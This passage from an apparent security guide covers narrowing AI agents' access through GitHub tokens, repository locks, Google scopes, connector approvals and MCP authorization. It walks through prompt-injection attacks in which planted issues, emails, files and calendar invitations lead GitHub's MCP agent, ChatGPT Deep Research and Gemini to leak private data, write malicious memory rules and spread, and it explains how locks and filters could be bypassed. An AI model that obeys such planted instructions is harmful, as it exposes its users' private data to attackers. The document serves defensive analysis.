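The read-only token for the public repository would have been enough for this request, but the next one might be to copy a bug fix from a private project, which that token doesn't allow. Lockdown mode keeps the private repositories available for later work but hides the outsiders' reports that the user wanted the assistant to look at.

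### Where fine-grained tokens fall short

Even fine-grained permissions can group different actions together. Write access to pull requests, which is required to open one, also covers approving one, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, because approvals, requests for changes and comments are all forms of review. If a stranger opens a pull request with harmful code and puts instructions to the assistant in the description, and the user asks the assistant to post a review, the token that lets it comment on the code in a review also lets it approve the code.

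To merge a pull request, a token needs write access to the repository's contents; write access to pull requests alone is not enough. But an assistant that fixes bugs needs the same access to put its changes on a branch, a parallel copy of the code. A token that can prepare a fix can therefore also merge it, or write straight to the main branch unless a rule on the repository prevents this. GitHub provides a link that fills in the token form for updating code and opening a pull request. It selects write access to contents and pull requests, plus permission to edit workflow files, which control automated jobs. Its description suggests removing the workflow permission if the user doesn't need it. That is worth doing, since GitHub warns elsewhere that workflow files can expose another token with different scopes.

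Tool selection can make up for some of this. The user can leave out the server's merge tool, but can't disable approvals without also disabling other reviews, because the same tool handles both. Leaving out the merge tool also doesn't stop the assistant from pushing files directly to the main branch. Branch protection, a repository setting that can require a person's review before code reaches the main branch, guards against this better than either the token or the server does.

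A fine-grained token also works for only one owner, either the user's own account or a single organization. Someone with personal projects and two employers needs at least three tokens, and can't use any one of them for a task that spans all three. GitHub says fine-grained tokens can't be used to contribute to public repositories where the user isn't a member, or to work as an outside collaborator on an organization's repositories, though it plans to close these gaps in time.

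The outside collaborator is the more worrying case. A freelancer with access to several clients' private repositories can't use fine-grained tokens for them, and a classic token with the "repo" scope would cover every client's repositories. Text planted in one client's issues could then cause the assistant to access another client's code. An open-source contributor who doesn't need private repositories can use the "public_repo" scope instead, which allows contributions to public projects without giving access to private ones.

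Fine-grained tokens also take effort to set up. On the form, the user sets an owner, an expiry date and a list of repositories, and chooses among more than two dozen repository permissions. The server's readme lists the OAuth scopes each tool needs but not the fine-grained permissions, so the user has to work these out from GitHub's reference pages. Scope filtering leaves every tool visible to holders of fine-grained tokens, so they may learn that a permission is missing only when a call fails.

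GitHub recommends separate tokens for separate projects. For the account in the example, one token per repository means thirteen tokens. GitHub's ready-made links set a lifetime of 30 days unless they specify another, so the user would make about 158 renewals a year across all thirteen. Separate read and write tokens would double the number of tokens to 26, and an account with 26 repositories would need 52, over GitHub's limit of 50 fine-grained tokens per user. Tokens without an expiry date avoid the renewals, but a leaked one stays valid until someone notices.

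Separate tokens protect the user only if the assistant doesn't hold them all at once. Each configured copy of the server uses one token, so the user must switch between copies for each task or run several together. Running thirteen copies in the same session would again give the assistant access to all thirteen repositories, as with the accumulated credentials that Hartman describes.

A fine-grained token with permission to read a repository's contents can read every file in it, with no way to exclude a folder of customer records or an old configuration file that contains a password. A company that keeps all its code in one large repository therefore gains little from choosing repositories one by one. Public repositories also have private parts, such as alerts about secrets committed by mistake. A fine-grained token needs a separate permission to read these alerts, whereas the server's tools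 for reading them accept a classic token with the "repo" scope.

An attacker can get this information out more easily if the assistant can write somewhere public. If the permitted repository is public, the assistant can leak the information in a comment or pull request there, as in the May 2025 attack. GitHub blocks recognizable secrets in such actions by default, but not ordinary confidential text. If the permitted repository is private, the token can read public repositories but not write to them, so the attacker has no obvious public place on GitHub to receive the data. The assistant would have to send it through another connector or some other channel outside GitHub, which the GitHub token does not control.

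## Locking a session to one repository

Users filling in GitHub's token form must choose repositories before they know the next task. Invariant proposed making that choice during the session instead. The connector keeps its broad token, but once a session has accessed one repository, a filter blocks any call that names another. The next session starts without a lock, so the same token can be used for the Pacman game in the morning and a private project in the afternoon.

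Milanta and Beurer-Kellner published the rule alongside the exploit, as a policy for Guardrails. It compares pairs of calls, one earlier and one later, both from a list of repository tools, and reports a violation if their "owner" or "repo" arguments differ. The owner matters because two accounts can each have a repository called "website". A version that remembers only the first repository has the same effect and is easier to follow:

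```
locked = nothing yet

before each tool call:
    if the tool is not on the list of repository tools:
        allow the call
    else if locked is nothing yet:
        locked = the call's owner and repo
        allow the call
    else if the call's owner and repo match locked:
        allow the call
    else:
        refuse the call
```

The filter never looks at the wording of an issue, so a cleverly written injection gets the same refusal as a clumsy one.

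### The May 2025 attack under the lock

Docker's post *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) gives the order of the calls in Invariant's demonstration.

| Call | Repository named | Result under the lock |
|---|---|---|
| List the open issues, including the planted one | The Pacman game | Allowed, and sets the lock |
| List the account's repositories | None | Allowed, if this tool is not on the list |
| Read files in a private project | The private project | Refused |
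| Open a pull request with the new readme | The Pacman game | Allowed |

The third call fails, so the owner's salary and his plan to move stay private if they appear only in files. But the planted issue also contained a request for a list of his other repositories, which the second call can return, so the assistant could still put the name Jupiter Star in a public pull request. Docker counts the final stages of the attack as prevented because there would be no data to publish, but that is true only if the filter also blocks the listing.

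Docker's gateway, a proxy between the assistant and the server, enforces the lock by running a script before each tool call. The script writes the first repository to a session file and checks later calls against it. In Docker's test, a request for a file in one repository succeeded and a request for a file in another returned a security error. The test confirms that the comparison works, but it didn't cover calls that name no repository. Two calls are too few to support Docker's description of the policy as "bulletproof".

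The session file also makes it unclear when a session ends. Docker keeps the file on storage that persists between requests, and its gateway accepts several clients. If two conversations share the file, the second inherits the first one's lock, and a user who has moved on to another project gets a security error. If something clears the file mid-conversation, the next call sets a new lock while the model still has the old repository's contents in its context.

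### Where to enforce the lock

A proxy receives each tool's name, arguments and result, so it can compare repositories whichever model is used. But it doesn't normally receive the user's request, so it can't determine which repository the user meant. Like read-only mode, a proxy has no effect on calls that an assistant sends to GitHub directly from the command line. GitHub's Agentic Workflows guard against such calls by running the agent in its own container behind a firewall and the gateway in a separate, trusted container, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026).

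The client, such as Claude Desktop, has more information, including the user's words, a list of every connector in the session and a record of when the conversation began. It could ask the user to pick a repository from a menu and set the lock before the model reads anything. The application's code would have to enforce the lock, because a model that is merely instructed to stay in one repository might follow a planted issue that tells it otherwise. Each application would also need its own lock, because a lock in one doesn't restrict what the same token can do when the user pastes it into another.

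GitHub can enforce the limit most firmly, by issuing a token that works for only one repository. The limit then applies to command-line calls too. However, GitHub has no access to the conversation or the user's other connectors, and someone has to name the repository before GitHub can issue the token.

### Is Copilot confined to its repository?

GitHub's Copilot coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, takes a task in one repository and works on it in a temporary environment on GitHub's systems. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent can't change more than one repository in a run, but the limit on what it reads is only a default. GitHub is more absolute in its guidance on responsible use, where it says the agent "cannot access other repositories".

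According to GitHub's page on MCP, the agent's GitHub connector normally uses a token with read-only access to the current repository, but it can use a broader token instead. Repository administrators control this setting, so the person who assigns a task may not know that someone has changed it. The agent also uses its tools without asking for approval. With a broad token, instructions planted in a public repository could again lead the agent to read private repositories and push what it finds to a public branch.

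Some protection would remain. GitHub says the agent never receives comments from people without write access, can push to only one branch, and can't approve or merge a pull request. But if a maintainer assigns it an outsider's issue, it still receives the outsider's text. Human review before merging would also come too late to protect a secret that the agent has already pushed to a public repository.

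### Ways around the lock

Many of the server's tools don't have the two arguments that the lock compares. In GitHub's tool list of June 2026, the tool for creating a gist, a small shared text file, takes a filename, some content and a setting that makes the gist public. A session locked to a private repository could use it to publish code without naming another repository. Gist tools are off by default, but the tool that creates repositories is on, and it could expose private data, such as a salary, in the description of a new public repository. Another tool adds issues to project boards and calls its repository argument "item_repo", which a filter that compares only "repo" would miss.

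A rule that refuses only calls naming another repository lets through calls that name no repository at all. Requiring every call to name the locked repository stops these, but it also blocks harmless calls such as looking up the user's own profile.

Code search is also hard to restrict to one repository. The search tool takes a single query string, and any repository restriction is part of that string. A proxy could add the restriction, but the search language includes "OR", so a carefully written query might get around it. Removing results from other repositories before they reach the model would be safer.

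The lock also covers only GitHub. If the session includes a mail connector, an attacker can send an email requesting code from the locked repository, and the assistant can send the code by email. This meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, even though the assistant has accessed only one repository.

Information can also pass between sessions through an assistant's memory. Suppose the assistant saves a note about a customer while working in a private repository. A later session, locked to a public repository, might load that note and post it in response to an issue planted by an attacker. Copilot's optional memory feature reduces this risk because it stores details about a repository for use when the agent works in that repository. But a session started from Copilot Chat carries over the chat's context, which may include material from elsewhere. Conversations in Slack or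 Teams can also enter a session.

A session locked to one public repository can still leak private information. An assistant with access to the repository's security alerts, unpublished advisories or draft releases could copy them into a public comment there.

Finally, an injection may arrive before the lock is set. A user might ask the assistant to check her notifications and then fix a bug in her billing project. If a notification leads to a planted comment on the web, the assistant may obey it and open a different private repository first. The session is then locked to the repository the attacker chose, and the filter will refuse the billing project. Locking the session to a repository before the model reads anything prevents this, and Copilot does so when a user assigns it a task. Similarly, GitHub lets the author of an Agentic Workflow list the allowed repositories in advance. If the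 author omits the list, the default allows every repository the token can reach.

### The cost of a legitimate task

Suppose a developer has fixed a date-handling bug in her private billing repository, and her private payroll repository contains the same faulty code. She asks the assistant to copy the fix. When the assistant reads the change, the session is locked to the billing repository. The filter then blocks its attempt to create a branch in the payroll repository, even though there is no attack.

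She could start a second session and paste in the change. She would then see exactly what crosses between the projects, but the second session couldn't read the tests or the discussion behind the fix. If ten more projects have the same bug, she needs ten more sessions. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner criticize token permissions as rigid, but a fine-grained token covering the two repositories would work better for this task than their lock.

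A gateway could instead ask her before the session moves to a second repository. Docker's *MCP access policies* describes a confirmation that the gateway sends back through the client making the request. If the question can't reach that client, the gateway denies the call, according to Docker's *MCP policy reference*. Answering one question per new repository is much less tiring than answering one per tool call, but someone still has to be available to answer, which may not be the case when an assistant runs overnight.

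### Blocking only private-to-public movement

Copying the fix between two private projects doesn't publish it. A looser rule could allow this and refuse only public writes that follow a private read:

```
private data read = no

after each tool result:
    if any of it is private:
        private data read = yes

before each write:
    if private data read = yes and the public can see the destination:
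        refuse the write
```

Under this rule, the assistant in the May 2025 attack could not have opened the public pull request after listing the repositories, because the list included private ones. The rule would have protected the project names that the lock might expose. It would also have stopped the leak Levi demonstrated in July 2026, in which an agent copied a private file into a public comment.

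It is hard to know what is private, because a repository's own setting is not enough to tell. pkg.go.dev's *ifc*, which documents a set of labels for the results of GitHub's tools, treats security alerts and lists of collaborators as private even in a public repository. It also treats the user's own profile as private, because the result includes the number of private repositories she has. Under the strict rule above, an assistant that begins by looking up its user's profile could not post anything public for the rest of the session.

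Search results get one label for the whole set. If one of thirty matching issues comes from a private repository, all thirty count as private, because once the results are in the model's context, the assistant can mix them in anything it writes. Checking the output for copied text would not be enough, since a paraphrase of a private file contains none of its original sentences. The label also has to follow the information into saved notes, files and later sessions.

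Private repositories can also have different readers. Suppose Ana and Ben can read the payroll repository, while Ana, Ben and Chloe can read the billing repository. Copying code from billing to payroll reveals nothing new to anyone, but copying code from payroll to billing shows it to Chloe. The simple rule allows both. A stricter rule would compare the readers of the source with those of the destination. GitHub's labels are designed for this, with the client looking up the actual readers when data is about to leave.

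*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub Next, a research team at GitHub, describes a more formal version. Each private repository has its own tag, and an agent may write only to a destination that carries every tag the agent carries. An agent that has read the billing project carries the billing tag, but the payroll project doesn't, so this version would also block the harmless copy unless someone made an exception.

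Tracking secrecy does not stop a planted issue from making the assistant put harmful code in a private project, because nothing private becomes public. GitHub therefore also tracks integrity, meaning how much the system should trust a piece of content. Its workflows can remove content below a chosen trust level before the model receives it. Assigning these levels takes judgment, and GitHub's two schemes differ. The labels treat files in public repositories as untrusted because outsiders can contribute to them, whereas the workflows give merged contributions the highest level of trust.

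GitHub has built much of the tracking, but enforcement is less certain. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), an early version of the labels from May 2026, leaves enforcement to a separate service. According to pkg.go.dev's *gh aw mcpg*, the documentation for GitHub's workflow gateway, the gateway enforces both secrecy and integrity. But GitHub Next says in its undated post that the workflows track secrecy without yet enforcing it, so they cannot prevent leaks between repositories. Until a test settles this, users would be wise to assume that private data can still get out.

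### What to lock in a mailbox or a drive

A repository is a fairly good unit for locking a session because it keeps related material together, has one main list of readers and appears by name in most tool calls. Mail and files have several possible units, each suited to different tasks.

| Unit | Works for | Fails for |
|---|---|---|
| Thread | Replying to one conversation | Finding something the same person wrote elsewhere |
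| Sender | Catching up on everything the landlord wrote | Summarizing the day's mail |
| Folder | A project whose mail or files the user has already sorted | An inbox that holds everything |
| Single document | Summarizing or editing one file | Comparing two contracts |

If a session were locked to one sender, an assistant following instructions in a stranger's email could access only that stranger's messages, and not password-reset emails from other companies. The system would need to verify the sender's address, and a forwarded message would still bring in other people's text. Locking to a thread offers similar protection when only two people are writing, but in a group conversation, an assistant following text planted by one participant could access everyone else's messages.

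For files, a project folder is the closest match to a repository, though people may share individual documents in it more widely than the rest. Locking a session to a single document is safer, but one document is often too little to work with. Google Drive can limit some applications to individual files, which makes a single-document limit easier to enforce there than a similar limit in a mailbox.

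With any of these units, the assistant often has to search before it knows which one the user means. The client could run the search itself, let the user choose from the results, and then pass the chosen thread or file to the model. This adds a step, but it keeps a planted message from determining which thread or file the session is locked to.

A rule about who may read a thread might suit email better than a lock. The assistant could send a thread's contents to anyone already taking part in it, and ask the user before sending them to anyone else. Replies would go through without a prompt. The assistant would have to ask before almost every forward, because people usually forward a message to someone who hasn't seen it.

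## Mail, calendar and file connectors: attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini

Soon after the GitHub attack of May 2025, researchers at two security companies found that a stranger's email or calendar invitation could similarly lead ChatGPT or Google's assistant Gemini to expose private data. OpenAI has since fixed two of these flaws, and Google has fixed a third. The two ChatGPT attacks didn't require write access to the user's mailbox, because ChatGPT only had to read mail and open web pages.

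### ShadowLeak: reading mail and opening web pages

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that gathers sources for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. Users can let it search the web and a connected Gmail account in the same run. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on a user who has allowed both.

The attacker sends an email that looks like routine business about a company restructuring. The email can hide instructions to the assistant in tiny or white-on-white text. Later, the user asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails and check every source that might help with taking on a new employee. The agent reads both the attacker's email and a genuine personnel email containing an employee's name and address. It then opens a web page on the attacker's server, with the employee's data in the URL.

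ChatGPT blocked the first attempts, including one that presented the transfer as something the user wanted. Later versions sometimes worked. Radware kept revising the email, using the parts of the model's reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, until the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests (Radware doesn't say how many it ran). A tester who stopped after the first few refusals would have judged ChatGPT safe.

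Read-only access to Gmail would not have stopped this attack, because the agent only read messages and never sent or changed any. Opening a web page also counts as reading, but the request sends an address to the server, and whoever runs the server can see what the address contains. "Read" and "write" describe what a tool does to the service it calls, so a tool that only reads can still give information away.

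The request also came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so an employer's web filters could not have detected it. In earlier attacks, the user's application had leaked data by loading an image from the attacker's address. OpenAI restricted image addresses to trusted sites, but Radware found no similar restriction on the pages the agent could open. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

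Radware recommends stripping hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, though this would not catch visible instructions. It puts more trust in software that checks whether an agent's actions still match the user's goal. Radware was also recruiting customers for its own product to protect agents.

### ZombieAgent: theft, memory and spread

OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering URLs, so it could open links only exactly as given. Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows a way around this rule. ChatGPT opened ready-made links in a sequence that encoded the data, and the attacker's server could see which links it chose.

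Radware reported this attack on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI, confirmed it four days later, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, ChatGPT may no longer freely open links from emails. Each time, OpenAI blocked the route for sending data out, as Willison observed of vendors in general. As these accounts describe them, neither fix reduced how much mail the connector could read.

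A second version of the attack planted instructions in a file. When the user shared the file with ChatGPT, the instructions made the assistant save two rules to its memory. The first was that whenever the user sent a message, it should read a particular email from the attacker and follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The theft could then continue in every new chat.

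OpenAI had partly anticipated this by preventing ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat once it had used a connector there. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still consult its memory first and use a connector afterwards. Saving the rules required write access only to ChatGPT's own memory, which no Gmail scope governs. In another attack, which needed no way to send data out, the researchers altered a medical history stored in that memory, leading ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

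The attack could also spread. ChatGPT collected addresses from the inbox and leaked them to the attacker's server, which then sent the same malicious email to each one. Radware's press release calls this "autonomous propagation", but the technical report and SecurityWeek both describe the attacker, not ChatGPT, as the sender. ChatGPT probably could not have sent the emails, because its Google and Microsoft apps could only read and summarize until March 2026, according to AI Productivity.

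### Gemini: a calendar event as the way out

In the third attack, researchers at Miggo Security put instructions to Gemini in the description of a calendar invitation (report quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). The instructions had no effect until the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether she had any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini can read the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of a user's events to answer such questions (Security Boulevard, *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats*, 2026).

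Gemini followed the planted instructions. It summarized the day's meetings, including private ones, wrote the summary in the description of a new calendar event, and gave the user a harmless reply. The attacker could read the new event if the organization's calendar settings made it visible to them. Miggo says this was the case in "many enterprise calendar configurations", while SiliconANGLE (2026) says "some". Neither gives a count, so it is hard to know how many organizations the attack would have worked against.

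This attack depended on Gemini's permission to write to the calendar. If Gemini had only been able to read it, it could have put the summary in its answer to the user, but not in an event the attacker could read. People may be more willing to let an assistant create events than send mail, but an event also delivers its text to everyone who can see it. The Hacker News quotes a similar warning from Praetorian, another security company, that any field, log or file a model can write to may become a way to leak data.

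Earlier attacks on Gemini had also used invitations. Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, quotes the abstract of a paper that demonstrated 14 attack scenarios that used emails, calendar invitations and shared documents against Gemini assistants.

| Attack | Reading authority used | Writing authority used |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | Gmail and web pages | None |
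| ZombieAgent, theft by email | Gmail and web pages | None |
| ZombieAgent, continued theft | A shared file, ChatGPT's memory, Gmail and web pages | ChatGPT's memory |
| ZombieAgent, spread | Gmail and web pages | None, because the attacker's server sent the mail |
| Gemini calendar case | Calendar | Creating an event |

### What changes when the assistant can send

Claude and ChatGPT can now act in these services as well as read from them. 9to5Google reported in August 2026 that Claude's Gmail connector could now send replies, and ChatGPT's apps had started making changes earlier that year. An assistant that can send mail can leak data by emailing it to the attacker, which restrictions on opening links don't prevent.

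Other tools with write access can do the same. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can manage the attendee list of a calendar event and share files in Google Drive. If a planted message led an assistant to invite the attacker to an event, the invitation could send the attacker the event's description, even without the generous calendar settings that Miggo's attack needed. If the assistant shared a Drive folder with the attacker, it could expose all the folder's files without copying any of them into a message.

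Permission to send email also makes it easier for an attack to spread. In the ZombieAgent demonstration, the malicious email came from the attacker's server, and a mail filter might block an unfamiliar sender. If the user's own assistant sent the email, her colleagues would receive it from an address they know, and it would pass a rule that lets an assistant read mail only from known contacts.

Such an attack grows only if each compromised mailbox leads to more than one other on average. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant sends the message to 200 people, a quarter of them have an assistant that reads it, and 2 per cent of those assistants follow its instructions. Each compromised mailbox then leads to one more on average (200 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 1), which is just enough to sustain the attack. If only 0.2 per cent follow the instructions, the average falls to 0.1 and the attack soon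 dies out. Real contact lists overlap, which would slow the spread. An approval prompt before each outgoing email would also slow it, but only if the assistant does the sending.

### How finely Google divides access

Google's scopes for Gmail separate reading from sending, but several of the broader ones combine them.

| Gmail scope | Reading | Changing | Sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Labels and headers, but no message text | No | No |
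| gmail.readonly | All messages and settings | No | No |
| gmail.send | No | No | Yes |
| gmail.compose | Drafts | Drafts | Yes |
| gmail.modify | All messages | Yes, except permanent deletion that bypasses the trash | Yes |
| mail.google.com | All messages | Yes, including permanent deletion | Yes |

A connector that only summarizes mail can use the "gmail.readonly" scope. A connector that prepares drafts for the user to check is harder to restrict, because Google has no general scope that allows writing drafts but not sending them. The connector's own software has to block sending, because Gmail would accept a request to send.

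None of these scopes can limit access by sender, label or date. If a user wants help with her landlord's emails, the connector needs permission to read all her mail. With the metadata scope, an assistant could see when the landlord last wrote, but not what he said. Google also has scopes for add-ons (small programs that work with Gmail) that grant access only while the user is using the add-on. Those would suit a tool that summarizes mail on request, but not an assistant that searches the mailbox overnight.

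Google classes most scopes that read mail as "restricted" and "gmail.send" as "sensitive", so it reviews an application that reads a mailbox more strictly than one that only sends mail. A developer who stores restricted data on a server must also pass a security assessment. These checks give users some protection against a careless or dishonest developer. But they don't narrow the scope, and OpenAI and Anthropic could pass them while their models remained vulnerable to instructions planted in an email.

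*Google Workspace · OAuth*, a third-party reference table, lists one calendar scope that lets an application see, edit, share and permanently delete every calendar the user can access, and another that only lets it view and download them. A connector with the read-only scope could not create an event like the one in Miggo's attack, but it could still read every private meeting, and the details could leak through a browser or a mail connector.

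Google Drive's "drive" and "drive.readonly" scopes cover the whole drive, and Google classes both as restricted. Google also offers a much narrower scope, "drive.file", which covers only files that the application created or that the user has opened with it or picked for it. If a user picks one contract under this scope, instructions planted in that contract can't make the connector open her tax return unless she has given the application that file too.

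The per-file scope works for editing a particular document but not for finding the contract that mentions a break clause, because the assistant can't search files the user hasn't picked. The permission also outlasts the task, so an assistant that receives a few files each week gradually gains access to many. The user may also pick a file that contains an attack, as in the ZombieAgent memory attack, where the user had shared the file with ChatGPT herself.

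### Why a mailbox is hard to divide

Strangers' messages arrive in the same inbox as salary letters, medical results and password-reset links, and an assistant that can read the inbox can read all of them. A mailbox has no equivalent of GitHub's separation between public and private repositories.

A repository's owner also decides what belongs in it, whereas mail arrives unsorted, and emails on one subject can come from several people. Emails about a broken boiler may come from the landlord, his letting agent, a plumber and the insurer, and the user may not remember all of them. She often asks the assistant for help because she needs to find the relevant messages, so she can't be expected to list them first.

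The request in the ShadowLeak demonstration poses the same difficulty. The user asked for the day's emails and for every source that might help. Limiting the assistant to that day's mail would have protected older messages, but it would have let in any personnel email from that day, and the attacker's email if it arrived then. Limiting it to mail from the personnel department's address would probably have kept out the attacker's email, but also any useful message from the new employee or her manager.

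Labels can fail too, because a rule that sorts incoming mail by subject line can put a stranger's message in the protected folder. Calendars are easier to divide because many people keep work and personal events separate. But an assistant looking for a free hour needs event times from every calendar, and anyone who can send an invitation may be able to include text that the assistant will read.

A separate account can provide some of the access limits that scopes can't. For a version of Claude that a whole team shares, Anthropic recommends a dedicated Google account, which can't see anyone's files or calendars until someone shares them. The connection form for that version has no scopes to choose, so the assistant's access depends on what people share with the account. This works well for folders and calendars but less well for mail, because the new account has its own empty mailbox and somebody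 has to forward each message the assistant should see.

### The controls in ChatGPT and Claude

Both assistants let users decide when to approve a connector's actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the choices that a user may see:

- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads information or changes anything.
- "Allow read actions" requires approval only for changes.
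- "Allow low-risk actions" approves low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be denied.

Some apps also offer "Allow all actions", which removes the extra prompts. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* warns that this option carries elevated risk, and the standard workspace-wide setting doesn't include it.

Anthropic says Claude users can set a tool or group of tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". They can also switch a connector off for one conversation without disconnecting the account. By default, Claude asks before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, and before it shares, moves or trashes a Drive file. In Auto mode, Claude can take these actions without asking unless an automated check flags them or the organization requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

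Beyond approval, ChatGPT administrators can enable or disable the read and write actions of many apps and decide what happens to actions that OpenAI adds later. In Claude, owners of Team and Enterprise plans decide whether members may skip approval for certain actions. They can also let a connector read while blocking all its changes, according to psthelyblog, a set of third-party course notes.

These settings restrict the assistant but don't always change the token. Anthropic notes that Google's consent screen mentions permission to send email, and says Claude normally asks before sending. A user who sets the sending tool to "Blocked" stops Claude from using it, but the connector still has Google's approval to send. GitHub's read-only mode similarly limits the tools but not the token.

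According to OpenAI, ChatGPT requests the Google scopes that its enabled actions need, and a company's Google administrator can refuse to approve a scope. If the administrator refuses every scope that allows sending email, Google will reject any attempt to send. The company then has to disable drafting too, because the scope for drafts also allows sending. Turning off an action in ChatGPT doesn't revoke permissions already granted in Google, so administrators have to review existing connections separately.

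OpenAI also lets some Enterprise customers restrict what content an app can read. For Google Drive, they can allow or block whole shared drives and, separately, users' own drives, but they can't exclude a folder or file. For Outlook, they can hide messages that carry chosen sensitivity labels. A company using Outlook could have used this control to keep a labelled personnel email from an attack like ShadowLeak, but the attacker's unlabelled email would still have reached the assistant. OpenAI lists no such control for Gmail.

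### Which controls would have helped

The next table applies these controls to the three cases, as if Gemini had the same settings as the other two assistants.

| Control | ShadowLeak | ZombieAgent | Gemini calendar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write actions off | No effect | No effect on the theft or the spread | Prevents the new event |
| Approval before each change | No effect | No effect | Shows the user a request she didn't expect |
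| Approval before each read | Shows a request she would expect | The same at first, but an unexpected one once the rules are in memory | Shows a request she would expect |
| Web browsing off | Prevents the leak | Prevents the main leak | No effect |
| Memory off | No effect | Prevents the theft from continuing in later chats | No effect |

Turning off write actions would have stopped only the Gemini attack, although it sounds like the strictest control. Requiring the user's approval would also have had a fair chance of stopping that attack, because a user who has asked whether she is busy on Tuesday has no reason to approve a new event. In Invariant's GitHub attack, the user might have approved a request to write to the repository because it could have looked like part of the work.

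Requiring the user's approval before the assistant reads her mail gives little protection when she has just asked it to do so. Approval is more useful once an attacker has planted rules in ChatGPT's memory. If she asks for a recipe and ChatGPT requests access to Gmail, she can see that something is wrong, unless she has already allowed all reading.

Separating web browsing from mailbox access would have been the most effective defense against the ChatGPT attacks. Some risk would remain, since Radware also leaked data, less reliably, through images that the user's own browser loaded. Separation also makes Deep Research less useful, because much of its value comes from combining private mail with public sources. A user could ask for a summary of her mail in one chat with browsing off, then take only the facts she needs into a second chat with Gmail off and no memory carried over. This is slower,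 but it lets her decide what information passes between the chats.

That arrangement needs a person present, but some tasks now start without one. OpenAI lets eligible users create tasks that run when a new Gmail message arrives, so a stranger's email could both start the assistant and give it instructions. The user can restrict the trigger to certain senders or subjects, but the task can still use all the access the Gmail connection has, including to messages from other senders.

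## What the Model Context Protocol requires of tokens

Google and GitHub decide how narrowly a token can limit access to a mailbox or a set of repositories. For connectors that use it, MCP adds rules about how the assistant's application obtains a token, where it may send the token and how it asks for more access. Most of these rules guard against token theft or against one program using a token meant for another, but they do little to stop a connector from using its own token on a stranger's behalf.

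The protocol's maintainers introduced authorization rules in March 2025 and have revised them three times. The latest edition is dated 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol roadmap gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next.

| Edition | Rules on tokens |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | An authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Tokens bound to one server, no passing on of a client's token, and separate consent for each client of certain proxies |
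| November 2025 | The same, plus rules for choosing the first scopes and for requesting more during use |
| July 2026 | The same, plus a check on who issued an authorization code; the client, not the server, now keeps track of earlier scopes |

### Connectors outside the rules

Authorization has stayed optional throughout. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server reached over the web should follow the rules if it supports authorization, but local servers still take their credentials from their environment. So the rules in the table don't cover a GitHub token pasted into a configuration file.

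The protocol's maintainers acknowledge on their roadmap that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". They plan to have local servers use the same message format as remote ones. That would simplify the software, but it doesn't specify where a local server gets its credentials.

### Tokens for one server only

A client must put the address of the MCP server it wants to use in a field called "resource", both when it sends the user's browser to the authorization server and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. The authorization server can then record that address in the token as its audience, the party meant to receive it. The MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it.

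Suppose a user connects to her employer's document server and a recipe server run by a stranger, and both accept tokens from the same authorization server. Without an audience check, the stranger could take the token the user's client sends to the recipe server and present it to the document server. An audience check makes the document server refuse that token. The June 2025 edition (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already required this check.

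Clients must send the "resource" field even to authorization servers that ignore it, but the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that binding a token to an MCP server works only when the authorization server supports it. Otherwise, the MCP server has to find another way to verify that a token was meant for it.

Audience binding also restricts a token only to a server as a whole. A token bound to GitHub's MCP server works there for every repository its scopes cover, so the binding would have made no difference to Invariant's attack. Because a server's address can include a path, the protocol allows an operator to run a separate server for each project and issue a separate token for each, but it doesn't require this.

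The July 2026 edition adds a check for assistants that use many authorization servers, one of which may belong to an attacker. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the client to send them an authorization code issued by an honest server. The client must now record which server should reply before it opens the browser. If the reply identifies its issuer, the client must compare that issuer with the recorded server before sending the code anywhere. The check doesn't protect an honest server that omits this identifier, which the maintainers expect to require in a later edition.

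### No passing tokens on

Many MCP servers give clients access to another service, such as a mail provider. The easiest way to build one is to accept the client's token and forward it unchanged. The protocol forbids this practice, called token passthrough, and requires the MCP server to obtain a separate token from the other service's authorization server.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons against token passthrough. The mail provider may apply rate limits or monitoring based on who a token was issued to, and passthrough bypasses those controls. The provider's logs may also show the wrong caller, which makes an incident harder to investigate. If an MCP server forwards tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token could use the server as a relay to extract data.

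However, the two tokens carry separate grants, and the rules don't require those grants to match. A client may hold a token that allows only reading at the MCP server, while the MCP server holds one that allows reading and sending at the mail provider. Only the MCP server's own code can then stop the assistant from sending mail, much as with GitHub's read-only mode. The guide does warn developers not to rely on a token's scopes without doing their own checks.

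### The protocol's own "confused deputy"

The protocol's documents use the phrase "confused deputy" for an attack on a proxy server that connects many assistants to one outside service. The proxy lets new clients register automatically and gives each its own identity. But it presents itself to the outside service under one fixed identity, whichever client is asking. With a calendar service, the attack runs as follows:

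1. A user connects her usual assistant through the proxy. The calendar service asks for her consent, she agrees, and the service stores a cookie in her browser recording that she has approved the proxy.
2. An attacker registers his own client with the proxy and gives an address he controls as the place to send authorization codes.
3. He sends the user a link that starts an authorization request for his client, and she clicks it.
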